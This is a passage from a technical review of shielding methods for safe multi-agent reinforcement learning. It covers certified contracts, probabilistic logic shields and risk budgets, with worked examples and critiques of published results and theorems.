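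The experiments compared cascading learning with a single shielded policy that chose all the agents' actions, and with MAPPO, a version of PPO in which the critic uses information from all agents during training. MAPPO had no shield, only a penalty for unsafe states. In the car experiment, cost was the sum of all gaps over 100 seconds.

The second task was a chemical plant with ten production units. Each unit observed only its own storage level and a timer, and it opened or closed three inflows every half-second. No unit was allowed to exceed its storage capacity of 50 litres, and units 9 and 10, which supplied consumers, were not allowed to run empty. Unit 9 could not ensure this by itself, because its outside supplier delivered too little to cover peak demand. It had to rely on the units that fed it, which relied on others further up the network. Computing all the shields took less than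 a second.

| Method | Cost, ten cars | Cost, chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading learning with shields | 26,435 | 172 |
| Single joint policy with shields | Slightly below the random baseline of 71,871 | 292 |
| MAPPO without shields, best result | 16,854 | 291 |

In the car experiment, an unsafe policy had the lowest cost. Brorholt and colleagues inspected it and found that the cars drove very close together, at the risk of crashing. Many other MAPPO runs ended with costs above 100,000, largely because of penalties.

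The comparison with MAPPO changes the learning algorithm, the shield and the training order at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The comparison with the joint policy is cleaner because both sides used the same learning method and shields. It suggests that most of the gain came from giving each learner a small problem. In the plant, each agent chose among nine actions, while the joint policy chose among 9¹⁰ combinations.

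The designer has to find the guarantees by hand, which Brorholt and colleagues call "an art".

### Certifying all the commitments together

Sometimes agents depend on each other's commitments. Suppose two robots carry a heavy crate, and each commits to never dropping its end. If one lets go, the weight pulls the crate out of the other's grip. Neither robot can guarantee its commitment without assuming the other's, so neither commitment can be established first.

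If two robots each commit to holding a crate as long as the other does, they can drop it together without breaking either commitment, so these commitments alone don't prove that the crate will stay up. Adalat and colleagues avoid this problem by checking all the commitments at once.

Their method starts with a candidate contract, which contains one local rule for each agent. Each rule must be a safety property and may mention only the facts assigned to that agent. In the opening example, agent 1's rule could be empty and agent 2's could be "always choose 0". (The rules describe states, so the model has to record each agent's last action before a rule can refer to it.)

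The algorithm first checks that the local rules together imply the group rule, meaning that any sequence of events that satisfies all the local rules also satisfies the group rule. If agent 2 never chooses 1, then (1, 1) never happens, so the example passes this check.

Next, the algorithm builds the product of the environment model and one automaton for each local rule, where a centralised shield would use a single automaton for the group rule.

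The algorithm then searches for states from which separate masks can keep every rule intact. It begins with all product states and repeatedly shrinks the set:

W₀ = all product states

Wₖ₊₁ = all product states in which no local rule is broken and for which some set of masks leads only into Wₖ

The masks must leave each agent at least one action, and every combination of allowed actions must lead into Wₖ, whatever the environment does. When Wₖ stops shrinking, it is the greatest fixed point, the largest set of states the agents can stay inside forever. The algorithm certifies the contract if the starting state is in this set.

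A single joint action already counts as a set of masks, each allowing one agent one action. Requiring separate masks therefore removes some joint actions but keeps every state where a centralised shield for the same rules would allow at least one safe joint action.

Finally, the algorithm chooses one set of masks for each surviving state and gives each agent its own mask from that set. If several sets qualify, it takes the one that leaves the agents the most individual actions in total. In the opening example, agent 1 receives both actions and agent 2 receives only action 0.

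The agents can now soundly rely on each other's commitments because there is no first moment at which any agent could break one. No rule is broken in the starting state, and from every surviving state, all combinations of allowed actions lead to another surviving state, where no rule is broken either. In the crate example, the masks would remove "let go" from both robots at once, and neither robot's guarantee would have to come before the other's.

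By Adalat and colleagues' first theorem, if a contract is certified and every agent acts within its mask, all the local rules hold and so does the group rule. Like every guarantee of this kind, the theorem depends on an accurate model. To use the contract without communicating, each agent must also be able to work out its own mask from the current contract and what it has observed, but it does not need to know the other agents' masks. Melcer, Tripakis and Amato (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Shielding*, likewise conclude that agents that can observe little must decide on a protocol in advance.

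### Pressure Plate

Pressure Plate, one of Adalat and colleagues' test environments, shows what a commitment can achieve. Three agents move on a 7 by 4 grid. One, the runner, must pass through two doors to reach a goal. Each door is open only while its assigned agent, the holder, stands on a plate. The group earns a bonus of 10 if the runner reaches the goal within 150 steps.

The specification says that the runner must never be trapped. Whenever it is in or beyond a door and has not yet reached the goal, it must have an open route back to the near side of that door. With Z for "the goal has been reached", I for "the runner is in the door", A for "the runner is past the door" and B for "the runner can get back", the rule for each door is:

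G ((¬Z ∧ (I ∨ A)) → B)

If a holder steps off its plate while the runner is beyond the door, the door closes, which breaks the rule, and the runner cannot prevent this. A mask that is safe against anything the holders might do must therefore keep the runner away from both doors for the whole episode. Adalat and colleagues gave their ordinary shielded agents this mask, so their runner can never reach the goal.

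The certified contract forbids each holder to leave its plate before the runner reaches the goal, and it assigns the runner the original rule. The shield prevents the holders from stepping off their plates, and the runner may then go through.

The contract keeps the holders at their plates once they arrive, but it does not make them go there. Going there would be a requirement of progress, so it is left to the reward, which increases as the holders approach their plates.

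In this example, the runner relies on the holders but they do not rely on it, so an ordered method like that of Brorholt and colleagues could probably handle the example too. The warehouse environment, RWARE, comes closer to needing mutual reliance. An empty robot that blocks a loaded one has to move aside, and in some states the two must take compatible actions in the same step because no action by the empty robot is safe against everything the loaded one might do.

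### When larger masks earn less

A contract that leaves the agents more freedom can lead to a lower return. In Level-Based Foraging, two agents on a 5 by 5 grid must collect an item of food that is too heavy for either alone. An agent that tries to load it without help fails and receives a penalty of 1. The specification forbids failed attempts.

When both agents are next to the food, each has six actions: load, do nothing or move in one of four directions. Loading is safe for one agent only if the other is certain to load too, so masks can permit loading only by forcing both agents to load. The alternative is to forbid loading and allow the other five actions. Adalat and colleagues prefer larger masks, so their method would forbid loading, and the food would not be collected. A stricter contract that requires both agents to load once they are in position would instead leave loading as their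 only action.

The situation resembles the Stag Hunt, where acting alone also brings a penalty and acting together brings the best result. In both, the agents earn the most under a shield that allows each only one action.

### Choosing a contract by its return

Certification shows that a contract is safe but not how useful it is. Adalat and colleagues therefore build a library of certified contracts before training and let a bandit algorithm choose among them. Bandit algorithms choose repeatedly among options whose rewards are unknown, when trying one option means giving up the chance to use another.

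Here, trying an option means training the agents under one contract for a block of 5 or 10 episodes and recording their average return. The algorithm tries each contract once and then always picks the one with the highest score:

score = recent average return + β × √(log(1 + N) / n)

In this formula, n is the number of blocks spent on a given contract and N is the number spent on all contracts. The second term is a bonus for contracts with few recent trials, and β sets its size. After each block, the algorithm multiplies all earlier counts and returns by 0.95. Old results must lose weight because the return under a contract changes as the agents learn.

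Suppose one contract has an average of 6 over 16 blocks and another has 5 from a single block. With β = 1, the bonuses are about 0.4 and 1.7, so the second contract scores 6.7 against 6.4 and gets another trial.

The second theorem concerns a deterministic policy that earns the highest return among all safe policies. If at least one contract in the library allows this policy in every state it reaches, then the best return available under the library equals the best safe return. Certified contracts allow only safe policies, so none can offer a higher return, and by assumption one of them allows the optimal policy.

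The approach depends almost entirely on that assumption. A sufficient condition in the paper is a contract whose masks leave each agent only its optimal action in every reachable state, which amounts to writing the optimal policy as a set of rules. The experiments searched much simpler candidates, mostly of the form "always p" or "p at the next step". They excluded the "weak until" operator, so they could not find rules such as "B waits until A has entered".

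By the third theorem, switching between contracts is safe if each episode uses one certified contract throughout, each episode starts in a state that the certificate covers, and all agents act within their masks. The agents therefore have to agree on any new contract between episodes, which requires occasional communication during training.

None of the theorems shows that the bandit will find the best contract, and Adalat and colleagues state that they have no convergence guarantee for it. Agents that have learned to cooperate under one contract may do badly in their first few episodes under another, even if the second would be better after more training. With blocks of only 5 or 10 episodes, the bandit could then favour whichever contract the agents learned first.

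*Contract-Based Design and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Temporal Requirements* (Dewes and Dimitrova, 2025) takes a different approach and proposes contracts for specifications that a system can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree. These contracts describe how the agents must coordinate to reach the best value of the overall specification, whatever the external environment does.

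### The 2026 experiments

Adalat and colleagues tested 15 algorithm variants in six environments. Eight variants had no shield, five had ordinary shields and two, based on IPPO and IQL, had contracts. The tasks were small, with two or three learning agents each.

| Environment | What the group rule forbids | Contracts considered | Contracts certified | Retained contracts stricter than the group rule |
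|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | A gap between cars that is too small or too large | 12,001 | 22 | 1 |
| Connector | Blocking another agent's reserved route | 4,097 | 81 | 1 |
| Flatland | Trains stuck in a deadlock | 4,097 | 337 | 2 |
| Level-Based Foraging | Failed attempts to load food | 4,097 | 390 | 1 |
| Pressure Plate | A runner with no way back | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| RWARE | An empty robot blocking one with a requested shelf | 1,369 | 16 | 0 |

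The large numbers of contracts are a poor measure of how much choice the bandit had. In every environment except RWARE, the number of contracts considered is one more than the configured limit, which suggests that the search stopped at its limit. Very few of the retained contracts were stricter than the group rule, and the others presumably expressed the same rule in different ways. Adalat and colleagues describe the library for Level-Based Foraging as small, despite its 390 certified contracts, and they set β to 0 there to stop the bandit from returning to safe contracts with low rewards. In Pressure Plate, the only certified contract was the one with the holders' commitments, so the bandit had no alternatives.

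In three environments (RWARE, Connector and Pressure Plate), no unilateral masks could enforce the chosen group rule. In Connector, for example, an agent has a reserved route to its target but cannot force a teammate off that route. The researchers left out the ordinary decentralised shields in RWARE and Connector, and in Pressure Plate they used the mask that keeps the runner away from the doors. These cases show that contracts can make shielding possible where unilateral masks fail. None of the 15 variants used a better way of splitting a centralised shield, such as the method Melcer, Amato and Tripakis published in 2022, so the results do not show that contracts have an advantage over such methods.

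Adalat and colleagues report that, where unilateral masks were possible, contracts earned higher rewards and came close to Shielded-Joint-PPO, in which one central network controls all agents behind a shield. They present the returns only as learning curves, averaged over three runs of a million steps each, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. In RWARE, none of the retained contracts was stricter than the group rule, so the shield worked because the algorithm certified the agents' masks jointly, without any extra commitments.

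Training with contracts took no longer than training with ordinary shields. In Flatland, for instance, IPPO took 1.04 hours to train with contracts and 1.06 hours with an ordinary shield. These times exclude the search for contracts before training, which is the step most likely to need a lot of computation as the number of agents grows.

### Conventions for a team

Choosing a contract means choosing a convention, such as who gives way or who holds the door. The designer strongly influences this choice even when a bandit makes the final selection, because the candidate rules can only use facts that the designer has defined. In Flatland, these facts include whether one train yields to another, and in Level-Based Foraging, whether an agent cooperates in loading.

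The bandit scores a convention by the sum of all agents' returns. If all agents receive the same reward, the best joint policy is a Nash equilibrium, because if any agent could gain by changing its policy alone, the change would raise everyone's return and the original joint policy would not have been the best. Such agents have no conflicts of interest, so steering them is only a coordination problem.

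When agents have separate rewards, maximising the total may require one agent to act against its own interest. In RWARE, for example, only the robot that delivers a shelf earns the reward, but an empty robot has to move out of its way. Adalat and colleagues say that individual rewards in their environments are generally aligned with the team's success, so they did not test agents with strongly opposed interests. If an agent would gain by breaking a contract, its mask still makes it follow the convention, but the convention is not an equilibrium of the original game.

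## Shields that reweight an agent's action probabilities

An action mask treats every action as either allowed or forbidden, which works badly when the agent is unsure of its surroundings. If a camera reports an 80% chance of an obstacle ahead, a masking shield must round this to "obstacle" or "no obstacle" before applying its rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) proposed a shield that keeps such probabilities and uses them to adjust the agent's policy. This shield was developed for single agents, and Chatterji and Acar later extended it to multiple agents.

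### The reweighting formula

A probabilistic logic shield needs one number for each action a in state s. This is P(safe | s, a), the probability that taking the action there satisfies the specification. The safety of the base policy π is the average of these numbers, weighted by how often the agent takes each action:

P_π(safe | s) = Σ P(safe | s, a) × π(a | s), summed over all actions a

To get the shielded policy π⁺, the shield multiplies each action's probability by its safety and divides by that average, so that the new probabilities add up to 1:

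π⁺(a | s) = P(safe | s, a) × π(a | s) / P_π(safe | s)

This is Bayes' rule. The result is the probability that the agent picked action a, given that its choice turned out to be safe.

Suppose an agent picks either of two actions with equal probability, and the actions are safe with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Probability of being safe | 0.9 | 0.3 | |
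| Product of the two | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| Shielded policy | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |

The safety of the policy rises from 0.6 to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75.

Because 0.9 is three times 0.3, the shield triples the odds of action 1 against action 2, whatever the base policy is. An agent that strongly prefers action 2 will therefore still take it most of the time. For example, a base policy of (0.05, 0.95) becomes roughly (0.14, 0.86). The shield only removes an action if its safety is exactly 0. A mask is the special case in which every action's safety is 0 or 1.

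### How much safety the shield adds

Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is at least as safe as the base policy in every state. A short calculation also gives the size of the gain. Write p for an action's safety and m for its average under the base policy. The shielded policy's safety is the average of p² divided by m, so:

gain = (average of p²) / m − m = (average of p² − m²) / m = variance of p / m

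In the example, the variance is 0.45 − 0.36 = 0.09, and 0.09 / 0.6 gives the gain of 0.15.

A variance is never negative, so the shield never lowers the safety of the next step, according to its own safety model. The gain is zero when all the actions the agent might take have the same safety, which includes the case where the agent always takes the same action. If both actions in the example had a safety of 0.2, the shield would leave the base policy unchanged, and the agent would still break the rule 80% of the time. This case is an exception to a proposition by Chatterji and Acar, who state that shielding makes a group's policies strictly safer whenever any agent's base policy violates its rule.

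If no available action has any chance of being safe, m is zero and the shielded policy is undefined. Shields synthesised from temporal logic avoid this by planning ahead to keep the agent out of such states. A reweighting shield doesn't plan ahead unless its designer builds this into the safety model, so the designer should make sure the model always gives some action, such as standing still, a nonzero probability of being safe.

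### Reading a shield written in ProbLog

Yang and colleagues compute the safety of each action with ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts can have probabilities. In one of their examples, a car has an obstacle in front of it with probability 0.8, and a rule states that accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is then safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The 0.8 reflects uncertainty about what the sensors detect, and the 0.9 reflects uncertainty about what will happen next.

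*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) uses a short ProbLog shield to stop an agent from driving into pedestrians on a grid. The table explains the shield step by step.

| Line of the program | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `action(0)::action(left)` | The agent moves left, with the probability that its base policy gives to this action. Similar facts cover right, up, down and stop. |
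| `sensor_value(0)::other_agent(left)` | There is a pedestrian in the cell to the left, with the probability that the sensor reports. Three more facts cover the other neighbouring cells. |
| `transition(left,left)` | The action "left" takes the agent into the cell on its left. The other three moves work the same way. |
| `unsafe_next :- action(A), transition(A,NextPos), other_agent(NextPos)` | The next state is unsafe if the chosen action takes the agent into an occupied cell. |
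| `safe_next :- action(stop)` | Stopping is safe. |
| `safe_next :- \+ unsafe_next` | The next state is safe if it is not unsafe. |

The policy and the sensors supply new probabilities at every step, while the rules stay the same. ProbLog calculates the probability of each combination of true and false facts, then adds up the probabilities of the combinations in which `safe_next` holds. The same program can compute the shielded policy, the safety of a single action or the safety of the whole policy, depending on the query.

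Yang and colleagues give a similar program for an agent that does nothing with probability 0.2, moves left with probability 0.6 and moves right with probability 0.2. A ghost is on the left with probability 0.8, and one is on the right with probability 0.1. Doing nothing, moving left and moving right therefore have safeties of 1, 0.2 and 0.9, and the base policy has a safety of 0.5. The shield changes the action probabilities to 0.4, 0.24 and 0.36, which raises the policy's safety to about 0.77.

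Like the abstract models behind temporal-logic shields, these programs include only what is relevant to the rule. The pedestrian shield does not model how pedestrians move, so it is easy to write but can evaluate only the next action.

### Rules that leave only one choice

A ProbLog rule can also make an action unsafe regardless of the state. Chatterji and Acar use this to build a shield that always picks the same action, here called a₀:

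`unsafe_next :- action(X), X\=a0.`

The symbol `\=` means "is different from", so every action except a₀ has a safety of 0. The policy's safety is then π(a₀ | s), the probability that the agent would have chosen a₀ without the shield. The shielded probability of a₀ is π(a₀ | s) divided by itself, which is 1. If the shield marks Hare as unsafe, even an agent that would have played Stag only 1% of the time always plays it. The formula fails only if π(a₀ | s) is 0.

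This shield needs no sensors or model of the environment, since the rule concerns the agent's choice and not its consequences. It is also no longer probabilistic in any useful sense, because the designer could get the same behaviour by removing Hare from the list of actions.

### Training through the shield

PPO is a policy gradient method. In the basic form of such methods, the update for an action is Ψ × ∇log π(a | s), where Ψ measures how well things went after the action and ∇log π(a | s) is the direction of parameter change that increases log π(a | s).

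With a rejection-based shield, the agent proposes actions until the shield accepts one. The update then treats the accepted action as if it came from the base policy alone, although the shield helped select it. Yang and colleagues point out that this mismatch can produce a suboptimal policy even when the shield has perfect information. They replace π with π⁺ in the update, so that training improves the policy the agent actually follows. They can do this because ProbLog's output changes smoothly with the action probabilities, which lets the learning algorithm calculate gradients through the shield. They show that their method, probabilistic logic policy gradient (PLPG), has the same convergence guarantee as an ordinary policy gradient method when safety information is perfect.

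Training through the shield also has a drawback, because the policy can learn to cancel the shield's effect. A policy network usually gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them. Multiplying an action's probability by p has the same effect as adding log p to its score. In the two-action example, the shield gives action 1 an advantage of log 3, or about 1.1. If action 2 earns more reward, training can raise its score by more than that. So when every action has some chance of being safe, the shield does not rule out any randomised policy and mainly changes where learning starts.

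The starting point still matters in the Stag Hunt. A shield that rated Stag 0.9 and Hare 0.3 would raise untrained agents' chance of playing Stag from about 50% to 75%, above the 60% threshold.

Yang and colleagues recognise that the shielded gradient can encourage unsafe actions that happen to pay well, and they add a penalty of −log P_π⁺(safe | s). It is zero for a completely safe policy and grows without limit as safety approaches zero. A coefficient α sets its weight. (Their printed formula subtracts the gradient of log P_π⁺ from an update meant to increase reward, which would make the policy less safe. As they describe the term as a loss, training must be meant to minimise it.)

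The penalty puts a price on risk. Suppose the agent acts only once, action 2 earns d more than action 1, and the agent takes action 2 with probability x after shielding. Its policy then has a safety of 0.9 − 0.6x, and training maximises:

d × x + α × log(0.9 − 0.6x)

With α = 1, the agent does best by never taking action 2 if d is at most 2/3, taking it half the time if d = 1, and always taking it if d is at least 2. Without the penalty, it would always take action 2, however small the extra reward.

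When a shield leaves only one choice, a₀, the shielded probability of a₀ is 1 whatever the network's parameters are, so its logarithm and the gradient are always 0. The penalty is also always 0. The agent behaves as the rule requires, but its network learns nothing from these updates about which action to prefer.

A designer should keep the shield in place after training. Yang and colleagues note that the base policy learns to work well with the shield, so it generally differs from the policy the agent would have learned alone.

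### The single-agent experiments

The 2023 experiments used three environments, each in an easier and a harder configuration. In Stars, an agent collects stars on a 15 by 15 grid and has to avoid stationary fires. In Pacman, the fires move. In Car Racing, the agent has to follow a track without driving onto the grass. Each agent trained for 600,000 steps, and every experiment ran with five random seeds.

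The experiments compared PLPG with ordinary PPO, with a rejection-based shield called VSRL, and with ε-VSRL, a variant that accepts any action with a small probability. The shielded agents received either perfect sensor readings or noisy ones from neural networks that were more than 99% accurate. PLPG used the noisy probabilities directly, whereas VSRL had to round them to 0 or 1.

The table averages the detailed results over all six configurations. Violations are totals over all of training, returns come from the last 100 episodes, and both are rescaled to a range of 0 to 1.

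| Agent | Violations, perfect sensors | Violations, noisy sensors | Return, perfect sensors | Return, noisy sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSRL | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| ε-VSRL | not tested | 0.46 | not tested | 0.66 |
| PLPG without the penalty | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| PLPG with the penalty | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

PPO, which had no safety sensors, averaged 0.78 for violations and 0.64 for return. PLPG therefore cut violations by more than half without reducing return. The paper's text gives smaller percentages, such as 50.2% fewer violations than PPO when PLPG had perfect sensors. These seem to be differences on the 0-to-1 scale rather than relative reductions.

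Yang and colleagues argue that rounding noisy readings makes an agent less safe. These averages give little support for this, because VSRL did no worse with noisy sensors than with perfect ones, and PLPG's lead over it was about the same in both cases. With noisy sensors, most of the lead came from the penalty, since reweighting alone reduced violations only from 0.55 to 0.49. PLPG also had an advantage because the researchers tuned α separately for each configuration to minimise violations.

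VSRL had no violations with either kind of sensor in the easier version of Stars, where local sensors show everything that matters. In Car Racing, it had more violations than unshielded PPO even with perfect sensors (an average of 0.76 against 0.58), while PLPG had 0.19. The sensors detect grass but not the car's speed or momentum. Blocking actions based on such incomplete information can evidently do harm, and Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent must be able to act slightly unsafely to learn.

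A large penalty can also increase violations. In the easier version of Stars with noisy sensors, raising α from 0 to 1 reduced violations from 0.29 to 0.01 and return from 0.95 to 0.74. Raising it further to 5 increased violations to 0.50 and reduced return to 0.17.

### The cost of looking further ahead

Exact inference in ProbLog is #P-complete, so it has no known efficient general solution. ProbLog therefore compiles the program into a circuit of additions and multiplications. The circuit can grow exponentially with the size of the program, but ProbLog has to build it only once, and each later query takes time proportional to the circuit's size.

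The added computation is manageable for a shield that looks one step ahead. Ascari and colleagues measured training time per 100,000 steps on a laptop. With PPO, adding a shield increased the time from 99.6 to 181.7 seconds on their larger map and from 105.9 to 126.2 seconds on their smaller one.

Looking further ahead soon takes a lot of resources. Yang and colleagues tested longer horizons in Pacman, where the shield needs extra sensors to detect more distant ghosts.

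| Steps ahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Compilation time | Evaluation time | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.29 s | 0.01 s | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.70 s | 0.08 s | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 1.70 s | 0.66 s | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 15.94 s | 27.39 s | not tested |

Ascari and colleagues try to lengthen the horizon without enlarging the program. Their agent chooses among options, which are fixed sequences of behaviour such as "drive to the next intersection on the left". The safety of an option is the expected product of the safeties of its steps, so an option with ten steps that are each 90% safe is about 35% safe. A separate network, the safety critic, learns this value from experience, and the shield then reweights options as it would single actions.

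Option shielding was tested on a map where the agent had a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous action, which made late braking dangerous. Compared with one-step shielding, it reduced violations by 75% when the critic was trained during the run and by 98% when the critic was trained beforehand. The sensors were perfect and the rules were correct, but the one-step shield had no information about the inertia. On the larger map, agents with the one-step shield had few violations but never learned to reach the goal.

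### Limiting the risk over a whole run

An agent that is 99% safe at each of 100 independent steps has a 63% chance of at least one violation. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) lets the designer set a limit p on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, rather than on the risk at each step. The method requires the designer to supply the safety dynamics, meaning the transition probabilities for everything relevant to safety.

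The method first calculates, for each state, an upper bound on the risk that remains even if the agent behaves as safely as possible from then on. It then gives the agent a risk budget that starts at p. Whenever the agent acts, it assigns a new budget to each possible next state. The average of these new budgets, weighted by the probability of each state, may not exceed the current budget, and no state may receive less than its unavoidable risk.

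Suppose the agent has a risk budget of 5% left. An action leads to a harmless state 90% of the time and otherwise to a state with an unavoidable risk of 30%. The action uses at least 0.1 × 30% = 3%, so the shield allows it and the agent keeps the rest for later. If the unavoidable risk were 60%, the action would use at least 6%. The agent could then take it with a probability of at most 5/6, or less if the alternative also carried risk.

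Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy the agent follows within this shield keeps the total risk at or below p, including during training. A reweighting shield cannot guarantee this, because a strong enough preference for a risky action can always outweigh a small safety factor. The budget also lets the agent take a worthwhile risk as long as enough of the budget remains.

The shield was tested with PPO on six tasks, with limits between 0.1% and 5%. The largest task was a version of Pacman whose safety model had more than 100,000 states even without the coins. The shielded agents stayed within the limit throughout training in every task. They generally learned somewhat more slowly than unshielded PPO, and much more slowly in a task where the direct route to the goal was too dangerous and they had to find a detour.

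Several later methods are designed to require less knowledge of the dynamics. *ProSh* (2025) works without a model, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of a learned critic. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are, and updates the shield as the agent gathers data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a range of plausible transition probabilities because shields built on single estimates violated safety in its experiments.

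## Training several agents with reweighting shields

A reweighting shield needs little change to work in a group, because each agent can have its own. Chatterji and Acar built a framework on this idea, Shielded Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (SMARL), which they posted in 2024 and presented at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in October 2025. They prove one guarantee about safety and one about convergence, but both cover less than a method for steering groups would need.

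### One step of training

Suppose two robots have to leave a room by the left or the right door, and each has a rule against driving over debris. One step of SMARL then works as follows:

1. Each robot observes the state, or the part of it that it can see, and its policy assigns a probability to each action. Untrained robots give each door about 50%.
2. Each robot sends these probabilities to its own shield, together with the facts that its rule requires. Here the sensors report a 90% chance that the left door is clear and a 30% chance that the right one is.
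3. Each shield, a ProbLog program, reweights the probabilities by these safeties, which gives 75% for the left door and 25% for the right.
4. Each robot draws its action from the shielded policy. The environment receives the joint action and returns a new observation and a reward to each robot.
5. Each robot updates its networks from the result.

In a turn-based game, an agent consults its shield on its turn. The shields are decentralised. Each shield may receive the other agents' positions, but not what they will do in the current step. This keeps the amount of computation low, and Chatterji and Acar note that it grows only linearly with the number of agents. At least one agent must have a shield, but the others don't need one.

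The framework has five shielded variants, which differ in the learning method and in how much the agents share.

| Variant | Learning method | What the agents share |
|---|---|---|
| SIQL | Q-learning | Nothing |
| PSQL | Q-learning | All parameters |
| SIPPO | PPO | Nothing |
| SCSPPO | PPO | The critic |
| SACSPPO | PPO | The actor and the critic |

Agents that share an actor still have separate shields and draw their actions separately. The PPO variants learn like the single-agent method of Yang and colleagues, with the shielded policy in the gradient and an added penalty for unsafe policies. The penalty had a weight of 1 in all the multi-agent games.

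### A loss for shielded Q-learning

Q-learning has no policy gradient, so that part of the method has nothing to attach to. Chatterji and Acar therefore use only the penalty and add it to the usual Q-learning loss. They call the result probabilistic logic temporal difference learning (PLTD). Training minimises the average of the following expression over steps stored in the agent's memory:

(r + γX − Q(s, a))² − α log P_π⁺(safe | s)

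On-policy: X = Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the agent took next

Off-policy: X = max Q(s′, b), over all actions b

The squared term measures how far the estimate Q(s, a) is from what the agent has just experienced. The on-policy version calculates the next state's value from the action the agent took there, which reflects both exploration and the shield, while the off-policy version assumes the agent will take the action with the highest estimate. The second term is the same safety penalty as in shielded PPO, again with weight α.

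With this penalty, Q reflects safety as well as reward. Suppose an agent acts only once, both of its actions earn 1, and the shield rates their safety at 0.9 and 0.3. The agent chooses by softmax, exponentiating its estimates and normalising them into probabilities. With α = 1 and equal amounts of data on both actions, the loss is lowest when the estimates are about 1.13 and 0.87. The agent therefore learns to prefer the safer action, but Q records that preference as a difference in reward.

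An ε-greedy agent picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. The penalty may have no effect on such an agent. A small change in the estimates usually leaves the same action ranked highest, so the policy and its safety stay the same and the penalty's gradient is zero. The penalty can affect what this agent learns only if the programmer computes it from a smoother policy.

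### The CartSafe check

Before testing the new loss on groups of agents, Chatterji and Acar tried it on a single agent in CartSafe, a variant of a standard control problem. The agent accelerates a cart to the left or right to balance a pole on it. It earns 1 for each step in which the pole is within 15 degrees of vertical and loses 1 for each step in which it isn't. An episode lasts up to 200 steps. The cart also has to stay out of the leftmost and rightmost quarters of the screen.

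The shield does not change the policy until the cart is inside one of these quarters. From there, it gives a move further outwards a probability of being unsafe equal to the cart's distance from the centre, on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability that the outward move is safe is therefore 0.5 at the border and 0 at the edge of the screen. Chatterji and Acar acknowledge that the shield intervenes late and could instead check whether the next step would cross the border.

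They trained Q-learning agents for 500 episodes in twelve combinations: on-policy or off-policy, ε-greedy or softmax, and with no shield, α = 1 or α = 5. In general, adding a shield did not significantly change safety, as measured by the shield's own program. With or without one, the agents mostly scored above 0.9 and improved little after the first 100 episodes. The shields did not lower the reward either. (The text gives five random seeds for these results, and the caption of the graphs gives three.)

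Chatterji and Acar suggest that the rule may have been easy to satisfy. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same shield did help PPO. Unshielded PPO ended with a safety of about 0.88, while the shielded PPO agents were almost perfectly safe within ten episodes. None of the PPO agents earned as much reward as the Q-learners. Chatterji and Acar point out that shielded PPO gets safety information from both the gradient and the penalty, while Q-learning gets it only from the penalty.

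Another likely reason is that reweighting has little effect on an agent whose policy is nearly deterministic. In CartSafe, ε could fall as low as 0.01. At that level, an ε-greedy agent that prefers the outward action at the border takes it 99.5% of the time without a shield and 99% of the time with one. During evaluation, these agents always chose their preferred action, and a shield can't change that choice unless the action is certainly unsafe. Softmax agents usually remain more random, so this doesn't explain their results.

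### What the safety guarantee covers

Chatterji and Acar define one joint policy as at least as safe as another if every agent is at least as likely to satisfy its own rule in every reachable state. It is strictly safer if some agent is also more likely to satisfy its rule in some state. They claim that a group's shielded joint policy is always at least as safe as its base joint policy, and strictly safer whenever any agent's base policy violates its rule.

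The "at least as safe" part of the claim is correct, since it follows from applying the single-agent result of Yang and colleagues to each agent in turn. The "strictly safer" part is wrong as stated, because reweighting changes nothing when all the actions an agent might take are equally unsafe. The proof relies on the shield raising an agent's safety whenever the base policy is not fully safe, but the single-agent result only rules out a decrease. The claim becomes true if the condition is instead that, in some reachable state, some agent might take either of two actions that differ in safety.

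The guarantee also compares each shielded policy only with its own base policy at the same point in training, not with policies trained without shields. A base policy that has learned to rely on its shield may be riskier than one trained without a shield.

The comparison is also limited to one step at a time. Ascari and colleagues give the example of a car that accelerates towards a green light, which is safe at that moment but may leave too little distance to stop when the light turns red. A shield that checks only one step ahead can make the whole run more dangerous. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with equal probability. Action A is perfectly safe now but leads to a state where every action is only 10% safe. Action B is 50% safe now and leads to a state with no danger. Without a shield, the agent gets through both steps safely 30% of the time. The shield raises the probability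 of A to two thirds, which lowers the agent's chance of getting through safely to 23%.

The most important limit for steering a group is that the guarantee covers only each agent's own rule. Suppose the two robots collide if they use the same door. Their shields raise each robot's chance of avoiding debris from 60% to 75%, as guaranteed. But both shields favour the left door, so the chance that the robots pick the same door and collide rises from 50% to 62.5%, even though each robot is safer by the definition.

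To guarantee the group rule, the designer needs individual rules that together imply it, as in the contracts of Adalat and colleagues. Even then, small risks add up when the shields only reweight. If five agents each have an independent 95% chance of satisfying their rules, the chance that all five do so is only about 77%.

Chatterji and Acar compare their result with one case in ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' proof for factored shields, but they acknowledge that their shields improve expected safety without guaranteeing safety at each step. A SMARL shield also receives only one agent's policy, whereas a factored shield checks the joint action of all the agents in its region and so could stop the robots from using the same door.

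### What the convergence guarantee covers

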